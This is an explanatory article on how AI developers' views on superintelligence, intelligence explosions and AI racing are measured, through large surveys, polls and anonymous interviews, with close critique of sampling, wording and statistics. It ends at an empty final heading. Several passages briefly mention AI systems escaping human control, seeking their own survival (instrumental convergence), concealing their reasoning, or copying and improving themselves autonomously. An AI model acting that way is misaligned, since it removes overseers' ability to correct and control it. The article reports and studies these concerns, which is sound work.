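# What AI developers think about superintelligence and the race to build it, and how their views are measured

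## Who AI developers are, and what superintelligence and an AI race mean

AI developers are the people who design, train and release AI systems, and the executives who direct the work. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) count five frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. A growing number of companies openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual fields. Yet the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of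 AI* by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues.

Researchers, journalists and campaigners have therefore repeatedly asked developers whether superintelligence is worth pursuing and how dangerous it is to race for it. The answers depend a good deal on who is answering and on what they understand "superintelligence" and "race" to mean.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable human. For example, a firm could use a single system for both bookkeeping and contract law and get results no worse than those of competent staff. Researchers define the threshold differently. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply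 than human workers. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, though the two sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in 2024 without defining AGI, so it is unclear exactly what the 51% who agreed that AGI is inevitable were agreeing to.

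Superintelligence is a higher standard. A chess program doesn't meet it, no matter how easily it beats the world champion, because it can only play chess. A system that outperformed the best mathematicians, drug designers and military planners would come much closer. Amadori and colleagues note that some writers reserve the word for AI that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence.

Since 29 September 2026, "superintelligence" has also had an official American meaning almost unrelated to the one used here. President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The text of his order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, equates the new term with whatever US law already classes as AI, which arguably includes spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave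 his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Executives have begun to pick up the usage. Musk adopted it in Trump's presence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Anyone quoting a statement that an executive or official made after that date has to check which meaning the speaker intended.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose a model finds a cheaper way to train models, its developer trains the next model that way, and the next model finds a cheaper way still. Parts of this loop exist. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). These systems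 write code under human direction, which is still some way from running the whole loop.

If the loop sped itself up enough, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-sustaining rise in AI capability. Chan and colleagues have in mind years of progress compressed into months or less. In their model, better software gives a company more and better automated researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. They represent the balance between these effects with *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

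Earlier estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* equals the average of those estimates and AI does all of the research, software quality would first double in about 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before (3.4 months, then 2.6). After roughly a year and a half, progress would run at ten times today's speed. These projections are highly uncertain because two of the three estimates have error ranges that reach below 1, and the calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data.

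Studies also describe an intelligence explosion differently. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that it eventually needs no human intervention. Grace and colleagues described technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years. That could happen with people still involved, so a researcher could consistently accept one description and reject the other.

A race is competition in which each company or country goes faster than it would if its rivals slowed down. For example, a company is racing if it wants three more months to test a model but releases it now because a rival will release next week. If it had planned to release now anyway, it would be competing but not racing.

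Amadori and colleagues call the strategic argument for racing the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The leader then uses that advantage to build weapons that could easily disable any opponent's defences, so no country can afford to come second. The argument works only if whoever builds superintelligence can also control it. People who doubt this expect the winner to lose control along with everyone else, so winning would bring little benefit. Two of the paper's four authors work at ControlAI, a campaign group, and all four concede that many experts don't fully commit to either view. Companies also face commercial pressure to race. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies "need to and want to win against each other" and that holding a model back is expensive. Whether a given company gains by racing depends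 on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Four groups that journalists call "AI experts"

Executives know about the budgets, the release plans and the talks with investors and governments. They also have the most obvious reason to shape what they say. The same founder remarked that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and sceptics among the interviewees thought that this pressure to raise money rewards exaggeration. In The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, dismisses the grander names for AI as "just marketing".

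Talk of danger is harder to interpret because it can both frighten customers and advertise the product's power. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so this one is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's executives fear than it looks.

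Researchers at frontier AI companies work with models that the public has not seen. One person who had worked at such a company told Field and colleagues that first-person experience of how fast things had gone mattered most, including the memory of past objections that turned out wrong. Current staff risk losing salaries and colleagues if they speak against their employer. There is also a selection effect. Interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" in the technology often leave universities to join, so some staff may have held their convictions before they saw anything secret.

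Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, but some have joined a competitor or a campaign group, which gives them a new interest to declare. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% in August. Someone who left in February would not have seen that change firsthand. "Insider" can mean a current or former employee, so it matters which one a source is referring to.

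AI researchers outside these companies are by far the largest group, and they make up most of the respondents in the big surveys. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. These researchers know the published science and can criticise the companies with less personal risk, but most cannot inspect unreleased systems. They also have reputations to protect. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that an academic who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

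Two studies offer only weak evidence on whether working close to the technology makes people more or less confident. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to it are more uncertain. Field and colleagues found that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics held more varied views. But most respondents in the first study worked at universities and answered in mid-2024, and the second study's frontier group had only seven people.

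### Why anyone asks developers, and where their authority ends

Outsiders ask developers for their views partly because they have no other way to see inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so much of the data that policymakers need about automated AI research exists only within the companies. Outsiders may be able to see even less in the future. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release.

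Developers can also act on their views by refusing to work on a project they object to, resigning, or signing a public statement, as employees did in July 2026. They may lose this leverage. One professor told Field and colleagues that companies will need fewer researchers once AI improves itself.

Politicians also listen to AI developers. Trump signed his renaming order hours after hosting nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for a White House lunch to discuss AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The paper by Chan and colleagues, whose authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, ends with recommendations to policymakers.

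AI developers can know how to build a system without knowing how it will affect society. The effect of AI on employment, for example, depends on employers, courts, tax law and what customers will accept, and a machine-learning engineer has no special knowledge of any of these. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and treat their predictions as one source of evidence among others. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and object to asking AI researchers for the probability of human extinction at all, because the question implies that researchers have privileged access to the answer and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

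The milder position seems better. A researcher's opinion on whether a model could conceal its reasoning deserves more weight than the same person's opinion on unemployment. But experts disagree even on technical matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

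There are five kinds of evidence about what developers think. In questionnaires, hundreds or thousands of researchers answer the same questions, though most of them work outside the frontier companies. Interviews cover far fewer people but let them explain their reasons, often anonymously. Signed statements show who was willing to publicly endorse a fixed text. Personal testimony is what individuals say for themselves, sometimes when they resign. Statements by executives and companies include essays, speeches and official filings, which lawyers or press officers may well have read first.

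### Beliefs, forecasts and preferences

An answer from any source can express a belief, a forecast or a preference. "Superintelligence would be dangerous" is a belief, and someone can hold it while doubting that anyone will ever build superintelligence. "It will exist by 2032" is a forecast, and "Companies should slow down" is a preference.

Reported estimates of extinction risk show how easily forecasts, beliefs about danger and preferences can be confused. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade, which is a forecast. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% with no stated period, which is closer to a belief about how dangerous the technology is. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three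 years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These estimates should not be averaged, because they differ in period and conditions, and none of them is a preference about what should happen.

Maya, an invented researcher at a frontier AI company, believes that superintelligence could kill everyone and forecasts that it will arrive by 2032. She wants her company to keep going at full speed because she expects a less careful rival to take the lead if it stops. She would also welcome pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development across all the companies, without necessarily stopping it.

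If a journalist asked Maya whether her employer should pause, she would say "no". Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed affects all projects equally. Maya would answer that question with "somewhat slower". Both answers are honest, and a reporter who heard only one would misunderstand her views.

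Real respondents' views can also fit together awkwardly. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, while 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were much more likely than those who don't to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend, as their greatest worry (5% against 1%). These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show how many individuals both want the fastest possible development and worry most about these risks.

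## Questionnaires: what large surveys ask, whom they reach and what they find

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the best-known questionnaire for AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It has kept nearly all of the questions the same from round to round, so readers can see how opinion has changed. Others have polled experts too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a survey that Müller and Bostrom published in 2016.

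A newer survey has superseded the 2023 round, for which Grace and colleagues published answers from 2,778 respondents. Researchers filled in the new questionnaire in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, so the answers are nearly two years old and may not reflect what researchers think now. Katja Grace, who leads the project, had written in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to Chalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), a forum post asking for newer data. Two press accounts, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) in Hungarian and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* in Czech, agree on the main numbers.

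### Choosing the population

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, rather than picking experts by reputation. This rule is easy to check and leaves little room for favoritism, but it limits whose opinions the results can describe. It includes a student who co-wrote one conference paper on medical images but excludes an engineer who has trained three frontier models and published nothing. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at these six outlets.

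Field (2025) used a looser rule to choose whom to survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which is separate from the interviews by Field and colleagues. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship, so their answers may reflect the programme more than safety researchers in general.

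Some "expert" surveys include many people from outside AI research. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 people assembled by two MIT groups. The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists from 37 countries, and two employees of an Australian bank. These people may well be good judges of risk, but their answers should not be treated as an approximation of what developers think.

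The choice of population can change a survey's results substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about AI risk. It asked them for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the audience also saw slightly different wording and answered more than two years later. Even so, the audience should not be treated as a sample of any broader population.

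### Inviting people, and the ones who do not answer

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They first tested payment on a tenth of the list, offering half of that group $50 and the other half nothing. The half offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50. They sent several reminders over ten days. They described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about danger would have no special reason to take part or stay away.

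The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. Portfolio reports that in 2024 AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, or 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The 2023 rate excludes 1,607 addresses where the email failed, and including them lowers it to about 14%. If the 2024 rate counts every address, 14% is the fairer comparison, and the fall was slightly smaller than the published rates suggest.

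AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, denies that a 15% response rate is low. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. It adds that O'Donovan and colleagues, whose survey was 53% larger, had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts is judging a competitor, but the comparison is a useful warning against ranking surveys by size. A survey with a typical response rate can still be badly biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

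Suppose that surveyors invite 1,000 researchers. A tenth respond, and half of those 100 people put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. The surveyors know nothing about the other 900. If all 900 would have given lower figures, the true share among everyone invited is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If all 900 would have given 10% or more, it is 950 in 1,000, or 95%. In general,

share among all invited = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × *q*,

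where *q* is the share among people who did not answer. If *q* is one third, for example, the result is 35%.

The real figures from 2024 are very close to these. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow the range. With 1,489 answers, the random error on a share near one half is about 2.5 percentage points, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from *q*.

Nobody believes that *q* is 0 or 1, but people disagree about how far it might plausibly be from the respondents' own figure. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected a large difference, arguing that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently.

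AI Impacts replies with data from the 2023 round. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so respondents did not leave in large numbers when extinction came up. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction first appeared on the third page, and many of those who left had probably gone by then.

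The surveyors also looked up details of people who had not responded. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and they gave higher estimates of the danger. Senior researchers also responded less often. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with over 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates.

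The best evidence against the idea that worried researchers raised the median by responding in greater numbers comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole group.

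These checks can't detect researchers who delete the email because they think such surveys are silly, since they may have the same sex, nationality and citation count as those who answer. Grace knows of a few such cases. Based on a tiny informal poll, they might make up 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that figure is too high. Suppose it is right, that all of these people would have given less than 10%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. Then *q*, the share of non-respondents who would have given at least 10%, falls from 50% to 45%, and the share among everyone invited is 45.5%, so the bias is small. For the share among everyone invited to fall to 20%, *q* would have to be about 17%, and none of AI Impacts' checks suggests a difference of that size. But the checks apply to 2023, and a smaller proportion of researchers answered the next round.

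### Wording the questions

AI Impacts tests its questions on volunteers, who think aloud as they answer so that the surveyors can spot misunderstandings. It also randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. They asked 661 others how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause this. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second question should have received lower estimates. But the median estimate was 10% for the second question and 5% for the first, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. With groups this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Naming a cause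 probably raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

Forecasts of dates are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a list of future years and asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by each one. They gave others a list of probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The well-known forecast of 2047 gives equal weight to both versions. The 2024 answers moved that forecast up to 2042, but the date for the automation of every occupation was still 56 years later, as Portfolio reports.

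The format of the answer can affect results even more than the wording of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment that the institute published in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

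This may not invalidate the AI Impacts figures. Grace and colleagues discuss a closely related result and note that it comes from college graduates in general. AI researchers have more practice with numbers. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk also tended to give higher figures, which makes it less likely that a few examples would have brought the estimates down to one in millions. These replies are reasonable, but nobody seems to have run the obvious test of giving AI researchers both formats. Until someone does, it is safer to rely on how answers to one question change over time than on the level of any single answer.

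A question can also introduce a topic that respondents would not have raised themselves. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about their main worry, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers rated a list of possible problems, and 46% said that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. False information came top, at 83%. The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can consider a disaster worth worrying about, especially when a survey mentions it, and still worry more about something else from day to day.

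### Summarising the answers

Surveyors usually report a median, a mean, or the share of respondents at or above some threshold. If five researchers put the risk at 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 60%, the median, or middle answer, is 10%. The mean is 18% because the highest answer pulls it up. Three of the five, or 60%, gave an answer of at least 10%. A journalist could truthfully report any of these three figures, but each would give readers a different impression.

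The median and mean in this example match the latest AI Impacts results. The table compares the two most recent rounds, using figures from Portfolio and from Grace and colleagues.

| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation by | 2116 | 2098 |
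| Extinction or severe disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Faster progress preferred | 38.4% | 34% |
| Current speed preferred | 26.9% | 29% |
| Slower progress preferred | 34.7% | 34% |

The median risk estimate doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points, so researchers became somewhat more worried but not twice as worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023 slightly fewer than half of respondents probably gave 10% or more on this question (between 41% and 51% did across the three versions). Once that share passes one half, the median can jump straight from 5% to 10% even if few people have changed their minds.

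The number of answers behind the 10% also needs care. SMARTmania attaches the median and the mean to 1,489 answers. In Portfolio's more detailed account, the 1,489 are the answers to all three versions of the extinction question together, while the 10% median belongs to the general version alone. The slip is harmless in this case. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the combined median cannot be lower than that. (Another 2024 figure worth knowing is that 26% put the risk at 25% or more.)

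The question covers both human extinction and permanent and severe disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses control of its future. Press reports often shorten the result to "the chance of extinction", but someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could answer 10% because they think disempowerment is more likely.

### Whether superintelligence is worth building

AI Impacts tells its survey respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, then asks how good or bad the long-run effects will be. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, while 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. The question about long-run effects is the closest AI Impacts comes to asking whether anyone should build superintelligence, but a person who expects a good result might still prefer not to take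 the risk.

High-level machine intelligence is also a lower standard than superintelligence. In the same round, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of meeting the lower standard, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Many people who called the outcome good may have been imagining machines whose abilities stay roughly comparable to people's for decades.

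Field asked respondents, in one multiple-choice question, whether we should never build AGI, build it "eventually, but not soon", build it soon but not as fast as possible, or develop more powerful systems as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is closer to superintelligence than most definitions of AGI are. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". The other respondents showed little consensus, either within professions or between them.

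With 111 respondents, the groups are too small to support much more than that. Field's percentages for profession (66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers) cannot come from 111 people, but they fit 86 exactly, with 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. The paper says that "36" of the industry professionals preferred rapid development. Since there were only about 14, this must mean 36%, or five people.

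Field also asked respondents whether they agreed with nine statements, before and after a short reading about AI. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Some of the 77% must also have agreed with one of the other two statements, perhaps because they think the danger deserves some attention but less than it gets.

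The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner, to believe that we can always turn a badly behaved system off, and to know less about safety research. On a five-point scale, agreement that we can always turn such a system off averaged 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Respondents who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent had heard of more safety ideas, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all seek certain things, such as their own survival. Field reports in the abstract that only 21% of experts had heard of the term, but this figure is unreliable because the paper's table implies that at least 37% knew a little about it.

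Field concludes that better communication should start with the basic concepts. That would help if ignorance causes the lack of concern, but the causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample is also small, and most of its safety researchers came through a single fellowship. In a group this size, a few people who are both very worried and very well read can strengthen a correlation considerably. Academics and industry staff differ much less from each other than from the safety researchers. They gave the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks average scores of 3.27 and 3.57, while the safety researchers averaged 1.57.

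More recently, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, they answered online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these researchers, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29.1% expected it to be bad. These answers are about AI in general and don't show what the researchers think of superintelligence as a goal.

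The poll mainly asked for forecasts about superintelligence, which it defined as AI that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Six respondents (5.9%) said that it already exists. On a separate question, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, but the definition of AGI required only the level of a well-trained person across many tasks. High-level machine intelligence is a much higher standard than this, so the Cybernews and AI Impacts results do not contradict each other on dates.

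### How fast to go

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that more researchers favoured "faster" progress than "slower". By the end of 2024 each option had 34%, and Portfolio reports that support for "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9%. Researchers had moved towards caution but remained about evenly divided. The question assumes that every project changes speed together, so the answers don't show what researchers think one company or country should do alone.

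The Cybernews poll produced more dramatic headlines. Playtech led with the finding that almost 40% of researchers want to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently uses the same poll and reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping it. If so, both figures can be correct, because the larger one also includes researchers who want to stop development.

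The random error in a poll of 103 people is large. For a share near one half, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 103) ≈ 0.097,

or about 10 percentage points either way. "Almost 40%" could therefore be anything from about 30% to about 49% of the researchers from whom the respondents came, and a narrow majority could easily be a minority. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that Cybernews drew its 103 people at random. If the researchers who replied were the ones with something to say about the dangers, the true error could be much larger, and no formula based on the number of answers would reveal it.

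The poll is at least recent, and one of its questions directly addresses why speed might be dangerous. Asked about AI that can improve itself, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. "Plausible" is a weak word, since a researcher might use it for a risk of 2% or of 60%.

None of these questions asks whether competition itself is dangerous. The MIT panel considered this, though most of its members may not be developers. Its 272 experts rated 24 types of risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, seeing their peers' reasoning before revising their answers. IDM reports that they placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks. But competitive dynamics was not one of the five risks that they thought would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a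 catastrophe by 2030 if cost-effective countermeasures were taken. The experts apparently think racing would be very harmful if it went wrong, but that governments and companies could do a good deal about it.

### How few of the respondents are insiders

Some insiders answer these surveys, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the participants who let Grace and colleagues print their names. In 2023, AI Impacts compared respondents in industry and academia and found a median risk of at least 5% in both groups. But "industry" covers both engineers at carmakers and people who train frontier models, so we can infer little from the comparison about OpenAI or Anthropic.

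A breakdown by employer would help, but perhaps not much. If one in twenty of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions worked at a frontier company, that would be about 74 people, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way. They would be spread over several companies with different cultures, too few to tell whether staff at one company are more worried than staff at another. The breakdown would also leave out every employee who does not publish.

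The companies could run much better surveys themselves, because they have a complete list of their staff and could get most of them to respond. Their safety publications are a sensible place to look for such polls. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites several of Anthropic's safety publications, including risk reports from February and August 2026 and the system cards for two models released in spring 2026. A system card describes a model's abilities and the tests the company has run on it.

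The reliability of a staff poll in one of these documents depends on how many people answered, how the company chose them, and whether their managers could see the answers. Employees may hesitate to tell an employer that its central project is a mistake, and the employer decides what to publish. Even if staff say that a model already does a junior researcher's work, we can't infer whether they want the company to automate the rest of its research, or how quickly.

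## Interviews: what researchers say when promised anonymity

A questionnaire can record that a researcher gives human extinction a 10% chance, but it rarely shows how she reached that number or what would change it. An interviewer can ask her, and can also promise not to print her name, which matters to people whose salaries and friendships depend on the companies under discussion. But interviews take a lot of time, so the samples are tiny.

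The fullest example is the study by Field, Douglas and Krueger. In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the automation of AI research. Eleven had worked at frontier AI companies, and seven of them still did. Of the rest, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits.

### Finding people who will talk

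Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14% took part. The AI Impacts surveys had similar response rates, but AI Impacts invited everyone who met a publication rule, whereas Field and colleagues picked individuals and deliberately included contrarians. They found some contacts through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with AI alignment mentors and that funded the study. They found others through snowball sampling, in which participants suggest more people to interview.

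Researchers often use snowball sampling for groups that have no public membership list, such as the staff of frontier companies. An introduction from a colleague also helps them reach people who would ignore a stranger's email. But participants mostly recommend people they know, and often people they agree with, so a handful of early interviews can shape the whole sample. At the end of each interview, Field asked for the names of researchers who might see things differently or who had thought deeply about the subject. Asking for different views widens the sample, but asking for people who have thought deeply probably narrows it, because someone who considers an intelligence explosion a fantasy is unlikely to have spent years thinking about it.

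According to SMARTmania, interviewers who filmed a series of conversations with insiders also recruited through their own contacts, and they admit that safety staff are over-represented.

### What the participants agreed to

Before each interview, Field read out a consent script. Participants could skip any question, and for 48 hours afterwards they could change their answers or withdraw. Field promised to remove identifying details from the transcripts, delete the recordings, and delete the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete. Participants spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

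Anonymity protects researchers from embarrassing headlines, but it hides them less well from colleagues, who may recognise them from a job title, a country and a favourite argument. It also doesn't free them from their duty to keep their employer's secrets, so anonymous interviews are a better source of candid opinions than of confidential information.

Field had 14 main questions and could follow up on any answer. Field first asked how AI would speed up AI research and whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion. Field also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence during 2027. The next questions were about whether companies would release a model that could do AI research and whether the participant's colleagues talked about these topics. Field ended with questions about risks and remedies, including, in some interviews, a treaty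 to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously.

### Why automated AI research worries them

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of them said this was because it would make the other risks worse, a worry Field and colleagues found in 18 transcripts. For example, if AI can already help someone break into a hospital's network, faster progress means that it will soon help more, and the hospital will have less time to prepare. In 17 transcripts, participants feared that regulators, institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

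The questions probably encouraged these answers. Field asked whether automated AI research would create risks or significantly amplify other ones, so the most common answer was already in the question. Participants also compared this risk with others after discussing it for most of an interview. They might have ranked the dangers differently if they had spent 40 minutes discussing AI and unemployment instead.

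At least 11 of the 20 participants who placed the risk among the worst also expressed doubts about explosive growth, since such doubts appear in 16 of the 25 transcripts. Holding both views is sensible, just as it is sensible to insure a house against a fire one doesn't expect.

The doubts mostly concerned resources and ideas. Participants raised limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was validation. A model can produce many ideas, but somebody still has to tell the good ones from the bad, and even experienced scientists are poor at this. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later post about the interviews, reports that 21 participants gave a clear view of the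 path ahead, and that 12 of them expected current trends to continue until AI could match the work of human AI researchers.

One researcher at a frontier company estimated when AI models will be able to complete week-long work tasks by themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, based on how long they take a person. The researcher assumed that this length doubles every four months and guessed that 40-hour tasks were about five doublings, or 20 months, away, which points to spring 2027. The prediction is unusually easy to check in principle, but according to Field, the trend is becoming harder to measure because it is difficult to assemble a set of tasks that take people several days.

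### Who will get to use the best models

Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, largely for competitive reasons. A company that sells access to a model earns money, but its rivals can then use the model too. Once the model does research well enough, keeping it from them may be worth more than the sales. One participant also expected companies to keep their best model away from anyone who might distill it (train a cheaper model on its output), and to sell their own distilled version instead.

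Other participants described pressures in the opposite direction. A frontier researcher said that AI companies know very little about other industries, so they have more to gain from trading with those industries than from trying to automate everything alone. People in three transcripts doubted that secrecy could last, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and rivals make the same discoveries.

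The figure of 17 combines stronger and weaker predictions. Of the 20 participants with a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves. By Field's later count, another six expected some mixture, such as a weaker public version. That makes 16, so the two counts must have treated at least one person differently, though the difference is minor. Citing "17 of 25" as a forecast of secret superintelligence could mislead readers, because perhaps only ten people predicted that.

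### Red lines and reporting

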